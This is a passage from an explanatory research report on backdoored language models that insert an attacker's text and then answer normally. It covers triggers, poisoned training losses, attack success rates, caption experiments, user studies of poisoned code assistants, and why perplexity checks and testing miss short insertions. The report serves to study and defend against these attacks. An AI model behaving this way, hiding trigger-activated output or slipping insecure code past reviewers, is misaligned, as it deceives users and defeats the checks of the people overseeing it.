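# Backdoored language models that insert an attacker's text and then answer normally: risks for generated code, prompt injection and tool-using agents

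## What is a language-model backdoor?

A language-model backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained or built into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular cue. *Simulate and Eliminate* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a mild example. When a user asks the model to identify the data type of a sentence about mountain climbers, it answers, "The data type of the given information is a string." When the same request opens with a short phrase about the current year, the model inserts "You are stupid." before the same answer.

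The phrase about the year is the trigger, the cue that activates the backdoor. The insult is the target text, the words the attacker wants the model to produce. The text after the insult is the continuation, which here is the correct answer. The continuation need not match the untriggered answer word for word. When asked for a sentence in a language other than English, the model gave a French sentence about a cute cat without the trigger and a French sentence about eating an apple when the trigger was present. It explained both correctly.

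Researchers first planted backdoors in image classifiers. The glossary of the US standards agency NIST (2025) still uses an example of this kind, in which a square of white pixels in a picture makes the model output a label chosen by the attacker. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes how backdoors spread to text classifiers, where a trigger word or phrase caused a wrong label, and then to models that write free text. While a backdoored classifier can only give a wrong label, a backdoored model that writes text can give a wrong answer, a slanted one, or a right one with something added.

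### How training creates a trigger

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the text so far. Software picks one, appends it, and the step repeats. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that these probabilities fit real text. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, write the quantity that training minimises as

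$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log P(x_t \mid x_{t-1}, \dots, x_1; \theta),$$

where θ stands for the parameters and x_t for the token at position t. The sum is small when the model gives high probability to the token that actually came next.

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. Pre-training uses an enormous body of text, much of it scraped from the web, and gives the model its general command of language. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as requests paired with good answers. Both stages change the model's parameters, so the model retains what it learned after the examples are gone. According to Zhao and colleagues, attackers often target fine-tuning.

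A poisoned example is a training example that someone has altered so that the model learns to link the trigger to the target text. With a harmless marker word as the target, a poisoned example might pair a triggered question about the capital of France with the marker followed by "Paris". In the survey's formulation the training set has a clean part, which pairs ordinary inputs x with their proper outputs y, and a poisoned part, which pairs triggered inputs x* with the attacker's output y_b. Training then minimises the two losses together:

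$$\mathcal{L}(f(x;\theta),\,y) + \mathcal{L}(f(x^*;\theta),\,y_b).$$

The clean part of the training data also helps the attacker by keeping the model's behaviour normal when the trigger is absent, but this does not always work. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) trained models on data from *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark of attacks and defences, and those models often produced the attacker's refusal message without the trigger. Instead of poisoning training data, an attacker who has the model itself can edit its parameters directly.

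*Rethinking Reasoning* (2025), a survey, separates explicit triggers, which are particular characters or sentences, from implicit ones, such as a writing style or a syntactic structure. A topic can also be a trigger. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input, so the prompt contains no suspicious wording.

Triggers also differ in who supplies them. *ConfGuard* (2025) distinguishes backdoors that the attacker activates by sending the trigger from backdoors that ordinary users activate unknowingly because the trigger is a common word. NIST's definition of a "trojan", a near-synonym for a backdoor, requires the trigger to be rare in normal use, since otherwise the odd behaviour would make users suspicious. Backdoors with common-word triggers don't fit that definition well, but they can still avoid suspicion if the attacker's text looks unremarkable, even when it appears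 often.

### Agents and tool calls

An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model receives a task and writes a tool call, which is a structured request such as a search or a shell command. Software executes the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes the next call or a final answer. Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, describe each turn as a thought and an action, which they write together as ta_i, followed by an observation o_i from the environment:

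$$ta_i \sim \pi_\theta(ta_i \mid q,\, ta_{<i},\, o_{<i}), \qquad o_i = O(ta_i).$$

Here q is the user's request, and π_θ is the model's probability distribution over what to write next. Each new action depends on the request, everything the model has already written and everything the outside world has returned, so a trigger can appear in any of that text.

A machine may also run the text inserted into an agent's output, whereas in a chat a person reads it. NIST notes that some applications build commands from model output and run them without human supervision.

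### Three things a trigger can do to an answer

Backdoor papers use the same terms for attacks that look quite different to the person reading the answer. This report groups the attacks by what happens to the answer the user asked for.

In a replacement backdoor, the model outputs the target text instead of an answer. The benchmark by Li, Huang and colleagues includes one in which the trigger makes the model give only a stock refusal, which they describe as a form of denial of service. The user will almost certainly notice the refusal but may not know the reason for it.

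In insertion, the target text comes before, after or inside an otherwise normal answer. The insult about the data type is inserted at the front, the position Li, Chen and colleagues assume throughout their work. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) puts the target text at the end, defining the output as y ⊕ t, the normal response y followed by the attacker's content t. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark for models that take pictures as well as text, has a target in which the model gives its main answer normally and then adds a suffix, such as an advertisement.

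A backdoor can also insert text in the middle of a response, within generated code. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, trained a model to include one harmless print statement somewhere in any Python program it wrote. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* uses a narrower condition. The model should add a fixed extra line only if the prompt contains the trigger and also asks for code, and it should answer any other triggered question normally.

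A steering backdoor changes the tone or opinion of the whole answer, or whether the model complies with a request it would normally refuse, so there may be no fixed string to find. Yan and colleagues built backdoors that made a model respond as if a hidden instruction had been appended to the user's own. In one, the trigger was any discussion of Joe Biden and the hidden instruction was to describe him negatively. Poisoning 52 examples, 0.1% of the fine-tuning data, raised the share of negative answers on that topic from 0% to 40%. Steering also lowered the quality of the answers, which GPT-4 rated at 5.3 out of 10 in a run with ten times as much poisoned data, compared with 7.3 for the same model without the backdoor. A backdoor that only inserts a line can, at least in principle, leave the rest of the answer as good as it would have been.

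The boundaries between these kinds of backdoor are not perfectly sharp. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) lists an "attacker-designated non-sequitur" among the responses attackers may want. This is replacement if the user gets only the non-sequitur, and insertion if a proper answer follows. The training method does not reliably separate the kinds either, since Yan and colleagues used the same hidden-instruction method for the slanted opinions and for the print statement. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) treats joining the target to another response as a way to strengthen an attack, and finds that this simple change can substantially affect both the attack's success and how well defences work.

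Insertion is the subject from here on. Replacement and steering come in where a comparison helps or where nobody has tested insertion itself.

### The claim about code, prompt injection and agents

Li, Chen and colleagues observed in their small examples that the text after the insult stayed reasonable and fluent, and took this to confirm that malicious output can blend into a normal response. They went further in an appendix, writing that this poses a "significant threat" in code generation, prompt injection and agents that interact with other tools. Part of their reasoning, given in the introduction, is that a backdoored model may suggest insecure code, and that if it has access to outside systems, those systems may execute malicious instructions. An attacker could also carry out a prompt injection covertly, just by supplying the trigger.

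*Simulate and Eliminate* mainly proposes a method, SANDE, for removing backdoors. The backdoors in its experiments put insulting phrases, chosen because they were easy to count, into the chat answers of two small open-weight models, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 with 4 billion. No model in the study wrote code with an extra line in it, read a web page with hidden instructions or called a tool.

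Extending the result to those settings is reasonable, because code and tool calls are also strings of tokens, but it is still an extrapolation. Text inserted into code or a tool call has to fit its surroundings, while an insult in a chat does not. A reader can skip the insult and use the sentence after it, but a stray sentence at the top of a program will cause a compiler error, and software that expects a tool call in a fixed format may reject one with extra words in front.

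Evidence on generated code, prompt injection and tool-using agents has to come from other studies. Yan and colleagues studied code generation in 2023, and Yang and colleagues studied agents in early 2024. One of the agent backdoors in Yang and colleagues' framework makes the model always choose a particular translation service while the final translation stays correct. This is close to inserting an attacker's text, except that the attacker controls an action instead of a sentence. *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (2025) combined backdoors with prompt injection.

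### What a backdoor is not

Backdoors and prompt injection both let an outsider get a model to do something its user did not ask for, but they differ in where the attacker's instruction is. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in the model's input, such as a web page or an email it reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. NIST attributes this weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. With a backdoor, the instruction is, in effect, in the model's parameters. The trigger need not contain a command and may be only a date or a turn of phrase.

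Deleting a poisoned web page ends the prompt injection it carries, but a backdoor is present in every application built on the model. A well-written injection may also work on many unrelated models, whereas a trigger should have no effect on a model that never learned it. Yan and colleagues add that their backdoor attack requires no intervention while the model is in use, and that well-meaning users can set it off by raising a topic the attacker chose. The two attacks can be combined, because a web page can carry a trigger as easily as an instruction.

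Backdoor behaviour also differs from ordinary model errors. Models can state falsehoods and write insecure code without anyone having chosen those mistakes in advance. With a backdoor, an attacker chooses the output and ties it to a trigger. That output may contain no mistake at all, as the sentence about the data type shows. One strange answer is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor. It is stronger evidence if the target behaviour appears reliably with the trigger and hardly ever without it.

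### Attack success rate

Researchers measure that contrast with the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the target behaviour appears:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{triggered inputs that produce the target}}{\text{all triggered inputs tested}}.$$

Li, Chen and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever the response contains the target phrase, and their main backdoored models scored between 99.97% and 100%. An insult followed by gibberish would score the same as an insult followed by a perfect answer. The score therefore does not measure the quality of the rest of the answer, which is what makes insertion distinctive. The study also reports accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions, but these test general ability, not the text after the insult. Its only evidence that this text stays good is the examples it prints.

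Yan and colleagues tested their code backdoor on 164 programming problems, measuring separately how often the planted line appeared and how often the program passed its tests.

A high rate also means little without a baseline. Li, Huang and colleagues report the rate with and without the trigger, for both the original and the backdoored models. On Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, five ways of planting a stock refusal averaged 90% with the trigger and 1% without it, so the backdoor caused nearly all of the effect. In their jailbreaking test on Mistral-7B-Instruct, the backdoored versions averaged 89% on harmful requests that contained the trigger, but the original model already scored 83% on such requests, so the backdoors added only about 6 percentage points.

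## Why does the answer continue normally?

The answer continues normally mainly because the attacker's training examples do too. In a typical insertion backdoor, each poisoned example pairs a prompt containing the trigger with the target text followed by the normal, correct answer. The model could already write the normal answer, so almost all it has to learn is to write the target text first.

### Two parts of the training loss

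Write x* for the triggered prompt, r for the target text and y for the clean answer. The attacker's output, which appeared as y_b in the earlier formula, is then r followed by y. A model's probability for a whole text is the product of its probabilities for each token given the tokens before it. The probability of the attacker's output therefore splits into a factor for r and a factor for y, and taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

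$$-\log P(r, y \mid x^*) = \underbrace{-\log P(r \mid x^*)}_{\text{insertion term}} \; \underbrace{-\log P(y \mid x^*, r)}_{\text{continuation term}}.$$

The insertion term starts out large, because an ordinary model almost never begins an answer about France with an unrelated marker word. The continuation term can also be large for a long answer, since every token adds a little uncertainty, but most of that uncertainty is there without the trigger too. Training has to remove only the excess, which is the extra difficulty of writing y after the trigger and the target text:

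$$\Delta = \log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y \mid x^*, r),$$

where x is the same prompt without the trigger.

As an invented example, suppose that before poisoning, the model gives the marker a probability of one in a million as the first word of its answer. Suppose it also gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 on the plain question and 0.5 when the marker comes first. With natural logarithms, the insertion term is 13.8 and the excess Δ, which measures the disruption the marker causes, is about 0.6, so the insertion term is more than twenty times as large.

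The same probabilities determine how strongly each token affects training. A model scores every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. The derivative of the loss with respect to the correct token's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gave that token. For the marker, the derivative is almost −1, the largest magnitude it can have. For "Paris" it is −0.5, and it shrinks towards zero as the model learns to answer after a marker.

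The continuation term does teach the model one new thing, which is to write the marker only once before answering. The trigger is still in the prompt after the marker, so a model that had learned only to follow the trigger with the marker might write the marker again. The model learns not to repeat it from the poisoned examples, which show the marker once and then the answer.

The model answers a new question with the same ability it uses on untriggered prompts, because it has no memorized answer from the training examples to copy. The clean part of the training data maintains that ability. The French sentence in the earlier example could therefore be about a cat without the trigger and about an apple with it. Many answers are acceptable, and the target text may make some of them slightly more likely than others.

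If the target text comes in the middle, the loss has three parts. With y₁ for the text before the insertion and y₂ for the text after it, they are

$$-\log P(y_1 \mid x^*) - \log P(r \mid x^*, y_1) - \log P(y_2 \mid x^*, y_1, r).$$

Only the middle part, the target text, is wholly new to the model. The last part may be harder than in the simple case, because the model might have to finish a sentence that the target text interrupted.

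### Examples that stop after the target text

Training answers normally finish with an end marker, a token that tells the software to stop generating. An attacker whose poisoned examples finish straight after r trains the model on a different loss:

$$-\log P(r \mid x^*) - \log P(\text{end} \mid x^*, r).$$

The insertion term is unchanged, but the model now learns to stop where it previously learned to answer. This produces a replacement backdoor with the same trigger, the same target text and possibly the same attack success rate. Whether the user still gets an answer depends on what the attacker put after r in the training data.

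An attacker could also compute the training loss on r alone, leaving out the end marker. The poisoned examples would then not directly teach the model what comes after r, so its continuation would depend on its other training. It might well answer the question, which is still in its context. This would be the best test of whether models return to the answer without being trained to do so.

### The backdoored chat models

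Li, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned their Llama 2 and Qwen1.5 models on data in which 5% of the examples were poisoned. When the trigger was present, the models gave the insult's first token a probability close to 100%, and the insult appeared in almost every answer. Training had therefore reduced the insertion term almost to zero, at least for that token. At such a high probability, random sampling hardly affects which token is chosen. Some scanners look for links this strong between a trigger and its output.

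The continuation has no comparable number, only the printed examples. One could get such a number by computing Δ over many prompts, or by deleting the insult and grading the remaining text.

The examples suggest how the models were trained. If the poisoned answers had ended at the insult, the models should have learned to stop there too. Instead, the models went on to answer the question, so the poisoned answers very probably contained the insult followed by the clean answer. If so, the models were trained to continue normally, and their doing so is not evidence that a model will recover by itself from any text an attacker makes it write.

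### Image captions with the target text removed

Two studies from 2024 scored the rest of the output separately from the attacker's target text. Both attacked vision-language models, which take a picture and a text prompt and write a caption or answer a question. The trigger was a small patch of pixels. The researchers made the poisoned examples by inserting the target text into correct captions, so the training data still contained the rest of the normal caption. They deleted the target text from each triggered caption before scoring it.

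Their scores include CIDEr, which compares short word sequences in a caption with those in human-written captions and gives more weight to rare, informative ones. Higher scores are better, and the original models scored roughly 95 to 135, depending on the set of pictures.

Lyu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *TrojVLM*, inserted a word, a sentence or a web address at random positions in the captions. They worried that the ordinary language-modelling loss would damage the rest of the sentence, because the inserted text breaks up normal associations between words. So they added a second loss. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that places words with similar meanings near one another. The added loss is the negative average cosine similarity S between the embedding the model predicts, ē_i, and the embedding of the correct token, e_i:

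$$\mathcal{L}_{SP} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S(\bar e_i, e_i).$$

They compute this average over both clean and poisoned examples and add it to the language-modelling loss. The added term gives partial credit for a prediction that is close in meaning, whereas the ordinary loss depends only on the probability of the exact correct token.

On Flickr8k images, the target text appeared in about 98% of triggered captions. With that text removed, the captions scored between 114.3 and 116.5, against 113.5 for the original model. Without the added loss, the scores fell by 2.3 to 5.9 points, to between 108.4 and 113.3. Lyu, Pang and colleagues show some bad failures from that version, including the phrase "eating a spoon" and captions that repeat the target text. But on average, ordinary training preserved most of the caption.

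*Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) makes the attacker's task harder by assuming that the attacker has the finished model but not its training data. Its attack, VLOOD, trains the model on 3,000 clean picture-caption pairs from a different dataset and 3,000 poisoned copies, with three terms added to the ordinary loss.

- A clean-knowledge loss compares the backdoored model with the original on clean pictures and penalises differences between their output probabilities. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical.
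- A consistency loss applies to poisoned examples. It takes the absolute differences between predicted and correct token embeddings, averages them over the tokens, and passes the result through a function that keeps it below 1.
- A weight λ changes during training and shifts the emphasis towards whichever kind of example, clean or poisoned, the model is currently handling worse.

The full loss is

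$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,(\mathcal{L}_{LM(clean)} + \mathcal{L}_{CKP}) + \lambda\,(\mathcal{L}_{LM(poison)} + \mathcal{L}_{CCP}),$$

where LM marks the language-modelling losses, CKP the clean-knowledge loss and CCP the consistency loss.

The ordinary loss alone preserved the meaning of triggered captions in tests by Lyu, Yao and colleagues, although they write that it cannot. On Flickr8k, these captions scored 111.4 with all three additions removed and 110.7 with the full method. Without the additions, however, the target text also appeared in captions for 62.7% of clean pictures.

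The three additions together fixed that leak, but each had a drawback when used alone. The clean-knowledge loss alone stopped the leak but also erased the backdoor, and the consistency loss alone raised the leak to 85.2%. The shifting weight alone kept the backdoor and removed the leak, but the score for captions of clean pictures dropped to 104.0. All three together kept the target text on 99.9% of triggered pictures and removed it from clean ones, with a clean score of 115.0. In this experiment, confining the target text to triggered inputs was harder than keeping the rest of the caption intact.

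The rest of the caption was not always preserved so well. The table gives CIDEr scores for captions of pictures containing the trigger, calculated after removing the target text. The TrojVLM figures are for the version that inserts a sentence.

| Pictures | Original model, no trigger | TrojVLM, with trigger | VLOOD, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k | 113.5 | 114.3 | 110.7 |
| Flickr30k | about 95 | 99.4 | 90.7 |
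| COCO | 134.7 | 136.8 | 122.1 |

TrojVLM's small gains probably come from the extra training rather than the trigger, since its attacker had all the original data and the backdoored models also improved on clean pictures. VLOOD lost about 13 points on COCO, but only on triggered pictures, since its clean captions there scored 135.1. One possible explanation is that the attacker trained this version on captions from Flickr8k. The clean-knowledge loss kept ordinary captions close to the original model's, but nothing did the same for triggered captions, which may have shifted towards the style of the poisoned examples. If so, the model's "normal" answers to triggered pictures resemble the attacker's examples and may differ from what it would otherwise write.

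Question answering shows a similar pattern. On VQAv2, a set of questions about pictures, the original model scored 66.1. With the trigger, TrojVLM's answers scored 65.4 to 66.2, but VLOOD's scored 56.6. VLOOD's answers scored 60.9 without the trigger, so the attack lowered the score even on normal inputs, and the trigger lowered it further.

Word-matching scores can miss changes of meaning, so Lyu, Yao and colleagues also used GPT-4 to check whether captions from the backdoored model meant much the same as the original model's. For VLOOD, 92% of triggered captions and 90% of clean ones passed. The test was lenient, since a caption passed if it contained part of the other caption's meaning. GPT-4 also wrongly rejected some matches, such as girls "playing" and girls "dancing" in the grass. The similar pass rates still suggest that the trigger did little extra harm to the captions' meaning.

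These measurements are better than printed examples, but captions are short. The target text can disrupt little in a one-sentence description, whereas a long explanation or a program has many later tokens that depend on earlier ones.

### When the rest of the answer changes

The derivation assumed that the model can still make out the request, but some triggers prevent this. Lyu, Yao and colleagues tested an older attack called Blended, which lays a cartoon pattern over the whole picture. It produced the target text on every triggered Flickr8k picture, but the rest of the caption scored only 6.9, and GPT-4 judged none of the captions similar to the originals. The same model scored 105.1 on clean pictures, so it could still write captions. When the trigger was a white square in one corner, captions scored 109.6, with almost the same success rate. Most likely the full-size pattern obscured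 the picture, or the model learned to ignore any picture that had the pattern on it. A short phrase added to a text prompt is more like the white square, because it leaves the question readable.

The target text can also change what follows, because the model predicts each later word from all the text before it, including the attacker's. *Inert* target text leaves Δ small, and the answer continues much as it would have without the insertion. *Steering* target text makes the usual answer much less likely.

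"You are stupid." has almost no effect on an answer about data types that follows it, because the insult has no bearing on data types. But after an apology for being unable to help, ordinary text goes on to explain the refusal, and a full answer would be odd. An opening that cheerfully agrees to a request can make compliance the natural continuation, even where the model would otherwise have refused. If the opening is a wrong figure, the model may go on to justify it. Li, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some openings change everything after them, which limits how far their insult examples generalise.

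Whether an inserted text is inert depends partly on the request and partly on training. The word "No" changes the answer to a yes-or-no question, but it may have little effect on a list of French verbs. An attacker could also pair an apology with a helpful answer in every poisoned example, and with enough examples the model would learn to continue normally after apologising. The continuation term would start out larger because the model would have to unlearn the habit of refusing after an apology.

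An attacker who wants to steer the model has less to train if a short, fixed opening already makes the desired continuation likely. Training can concentrate on that opening and leave the rest to the model's existing behavior. The result is a steering backdoor of the kind described earlier.

### What happens inside the model

If the insertion and the continuation are separate, it should be possible to disrupt one and keep the other. Lyu, Pang and colleagues did something close to this. They kept only the 1% of image tokens that contained the trigger (tokens are the internal pieces into which the model divides a picture) and set the rest to zero. In their example, the model wrote the target sentence followed by a stock description of a man in a white shirt and black pants. With no visual information, it wrote only the stock description. The trigger was enough to produce the target text, but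 the rest of the caption became generic without the picture.

Heat maps of the picture regions that contributed to the output support the same conclusion. When a picture contained the trigger, the backdoored model drew on both the trigger patch and the objects relevant to the question. The maps cover only a few pictures, and they show where information came from but not how the model used it.

*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) describes how trigger words capture a backdoored classifier's attention, the mechanism by which a model draws information from other tokens. In a film review, attention moved from the word "brilliant" to the trigger word "entirely". This suits an attack meant to override the content and force a wrong label. An insertion backdoor, however, has to leave enough attention on the content for the model to answer the question.

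*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) follows a trigger through the layers, or successive stages of calculation, of Gaperon-8B, a model whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during pre-training. A nine-token Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French. In the first 10% to 20% of the layers, several attention heads, which carry information between tokens, combine the phrase into a signal at the last position in the input, where the model predicts the next token. The model then carries this signal separately from its normal representation of which language it is using.

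*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) also finds that the signal forms early, at 7.5% to 25% of the way through models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. But some of the attention heads involved also handle French and German in ordinary text, which suggests more overlap with the model's normal processing. The two results are compatible if the same heads carry both kinds of information in different forms.

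Both studies fit the idea that a backdoor adds a trigger detector to a model and leaves its other abilities largely intact. However, language switching is a steering behaviour whose effect has to last for the whole answer. In an insertion backdoor, the trigger's influence has to end once the target text is complete, even though the trigger is still in the prompt, and neither study traces how a model does that.

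## Why is it hard to notice?

An insertion backdoor can go unnoticed for four reasons. The model still completes the task, so there is no failure to investigate. The trigger may be too rare to turn up in testing. The target text may look like the text around it, and often nobody reads the output. These reasons don't all have to apply. The insult in the example about mountain climbers leaves the answer correct and might never appear in a test, but anyone who read the answer would see it.

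### The task still succeeds

People usually look for a fault when something has gone wrong, such as a model suddenly refusing ordinary requests. If the model inserts extra text and then answers correctly, users still get what they asked for, so they have less reason to look. Programmers usually check code by running it on inputs with known results, but such tests are much better at finding missing behaviour than extra behaviour. A function that sorts a list correctly and also writes a harmless marker to a log file will pass every test of whether the list is sorted.

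*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) studied what developers do with working code from a poisoned assistant. The researchers trained CodeGen, an open code-writing model with 6.1 billion parameters, to suggest insecure code whenever a request contained certain ordinary technical terms, and built the model into a popular code editor. Thirty professional developers from three companies, 12 of them security specialists, each attempted three short tasks: encrypting social security numbers, querying a student database and looking up the internet address of a domain.

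Ten of the developers had a generation tool, which wrote code from a description. Ten had a completion tool, which suggested the next piece of code as they typed, and ten had no assistant. The researchers did not tell the developers that the tools were poisoned or that the study was about security.

Every program worked except one developer's encryption code. The table gives the share of developers whose code contained each weakness and, in brackets, the share who took it from the poisoned suggestion.

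| Weakness | Generation tool | Completion tool | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 100% (90%) | 80% (40%) | 44% |
| Weak encryption mode | 80% (80%) | 30% (30%) | 11% |
| Database query open to injected commands | 90% (90%) | 80% (30%) | 90% |
| System command open to injected commands | 70% (70%) | 50% (30%) | 20% |

Most developers given the code generation tool skimmed its code and mainly checked that it did what the task required. Four of them were not confident that they understood it. One man rejected the tool's suggestions on two tasks, but only because he was unsure it was reliable. He told the researchers he would gladly have used its code if he had known that it worked.

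The security specialists did no better overall, although there were only four in each group. Most knew about the kinds of weakness involved, and some sensed that the study was about security. One said he was in too much of a hurry to make his code secure.

On the database task, nine of the ten developers without an assistant wrote vulnerable queries too, so the poisoned tool changed where the weakness came from without making it more common. The study also had no group with an unpoisoned assistant, so it can't separate the effect of poisoning from the effect of relying on an assistant. Earlier research on ordinary assistants is mixed. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) cites a finding that developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure, while Oh and colleagues cite a study of students that found no increase in serious security bugs.

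Telling developers that security matters doesn't seem to be enough to make them notice insecure code. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers worked both with and without GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, knowing that the researchers would evaluate security. Copilot helped them write working code, but nobody produced a fully secure implementation with or without it. Many did not realise that their finished code was insecure.

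These experiments tested weak choices in code that the task required. Any encryption program needs a key, for example, so a bad key does not look out of place. The task does not require an inserted line, so an attentive reader has more reason to question it. The experiments are good evidence that people tend to accept code once it works, but they do not measure how often people notice an extra line.

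### The trigger is rare in testing

Suppose that 1 prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger, and that a developer tests the model on 10,000 prompts drawn at random from the same mix. The chance that at least one test prompt contains the trigger is

$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^{10{,}000} \approx 9.5\%.$$

If one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger, a test would need about 300,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including it even once. If a service handles a million prompts a day, about ten of them would contain the trigger, but people may no longer be checking the model's answers closely once it is in use.

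Finding no insertions in a test also doesn't rule out a backdoor. If nobody sees an insertion in the responses to 10,000 prompts, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3 prompts in 10,000 cause one. The true rate in this example is thirty times lower than that limit.

This calculation makes the backdoor look easier to notice than it is, because it assumes the test prompts resemble those in real use. If the trigger is an arbitrary string known only to the attacker, ordinary prompts would almost never contain it, however many the developer tried. A test made up of exam questions could easily leave out the topic that serves as the trigger, and prompts collected this year are unlikely to contain next year's date.

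Someone also has to recognise the insertion when it appears. A test that only checks for correct answers may give full marks to a response that contains the target text followed by the right answer. Even if the scoring software marks that response wrong, one error in 10,000 lowers the score by only a hundredth of a percentage point. Poisoned agents can be hard to tell from clean ones by their benchmark scores for much the same reason.

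A rare trigger is less useful to an attacker who relies on ordinary users to supply it, because the backdoor will seldom activate. If the trigger appeared in 1 prompt in 1,000, the same test would include about ten triggered prompts on average, and almost certainly at least one. But the developer would still have to notice something wrong in the answers. Oh and colleagues chose triggers that anyone asking for that kind of code might use, so even a small set of coding requests would probably have contained them, but a developer who checked only that the code ran correctly would still have found nothing wrong.

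### The target text can resemble its surroundings

A reader would easily notice the insult in *Simulate and Eliminate*. The same is true of "Get out of my way!", which ends the poisoned translations in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Such phrases are convenient for researchers, but a study that uses them can't show that people would overlook the target text.

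Li, Chen and colleagues assume that people would notice the attacker's target text. When neither the trigger nor the target text is known, their removal method, SANDE, needs someone to find at least a fragment of the target text, and they write that manual inspection can do this easily. In their experiments, they gave the method the first token of that text. They argue that target text usually reveals the attacker's purpose, because otherwise the backdoor would be "meaningless".

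That argument fits insults and political slant better than it fits code. An insult has to be understood to have its effect, but a line of code can take effect when a computer runs it, even if nobody understands it. The same paper's claim that malicious output can blend into a normal response hardly fits the insult but is more plausible for code.

People can miss a weakness in code even when they know there is one. In a survey, Oh and colleagues showed 238 people, mostly computer science students, two pieces of code and asked them to identify the vulnerable lines. About four-fifths had reported some experience in computer security. In one piece of code, 41% found a weakness in how the program handled a security key. In the other, 18% found a weakness in its encryption. Only 20 people, or 8%, found both.

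The fixed key in the laboratory study was a string of letters and digits that looked random, as a proper key would. It was unsafe because the program used the same string every time, which a reader would have to work out from how the code obtained it. Text inserted for an attacker could look just as routine if it followed the naming and layout of the surrounding code.

### Short insertions in long answers

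Software can also check whether a piece of text looks out of place. One common measure is perplexity, which is low when a language model finds a text predictable and high when it finds the text surprising. For a text of N tokens, where the model gives the token at position t a probability p_t, it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_t\right).$$

If the model assigns each token in a text a probability of 0.5, the text's perplexity is 2.0, the same as if two tokens were equally likely at every step.

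Because perplexity is based on an average, a long answer can hide a short insertion. Suppose that a reference model, meaning a second model without the backdoor, gives each of four inserted tokens a probability of 0.0001 and every other token a probability of 0.5. With m ordinary tokens, the perplexity of the whole answer is

$$\exp\left(\frac{m\log 2 + 4\log 10{,}000}{m+4}\right).$$

With 60 ordinary tokens, the whole-answer score is about 3.4, well above the 2.0 it would be without the insertion. With 600, it is about 2.1, although the inserted tokens are just as improbable. An answer with no insertion would score the same if its tokens had a probability of 0.47 instead of 0.5. Ordinary answers vary by more than that, so no threshold on the whole-answer score could reliably flag the longer answer.

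Inserted text is easier to detect when the answer is scored in smaller pieces. If the four tokens fall in a sentence with six ordinary ones, that sentence has a perplexity of about 60. When Chen and colleagues search training data for poisoned examples, they divide responses into sentences because a short malicious output changes the statistics of a long text only slightly. They score each sentence by how many of its short word sequences also appear in a reference model's answer, and use the lowest score to decide whether the example is suspicious.

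Checking more pieces also creates more chances of a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless ten-token sentences and its errors are independent, an answer with sixty such sentences has a 45% chance of at least one false alarm. A model can assign low probability to harmless text, such as unusual names, quotations and error messages.

A strict perplexity filter can flag most clean text as suspicious. Chen and colleagues tested ONION, an older method that looks for triggers by removing words one at a time and measuring the change in perplexity. With the threshold at zero, it caught every training example that contained a rare-word trigger in two translation datasets, but it also flagged 76.5% of the clean examples in one dataset and 85.4% in the other. ONION looks for triggers in prompts, so these figures do not show how well perplexity would work on target text in answers.

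Perplexity depends on the model used to compute it as well as on the length of the text. Once the trigger is present, a backdoored model assigns a high probability to the attacker's text, as it did to the insult. If each of the four inserted tokens has a probability of 1, an answer with 60 ordinary tokens has a perplexity of 1.9 with the insertion and 2.0 without it. A check based on the backdoored model's own probabilities would therefore rate the altered answer as more normal than the clean one. Comparing each token's probability with its probability under a reference model avoids both this problem and the averaging, provided that the reference model does not have the same backdoor.

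### Often nobody reads the output

In a chat, the person who asked the question normally reads the answer, but generated code may reach a product with much less attention. In many teams, a developer proposes a change as a pull request, which colleagues can examine before someone merges it into the shared code. This review is the obvious chance for a person to notice an unexplained line.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows this process at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

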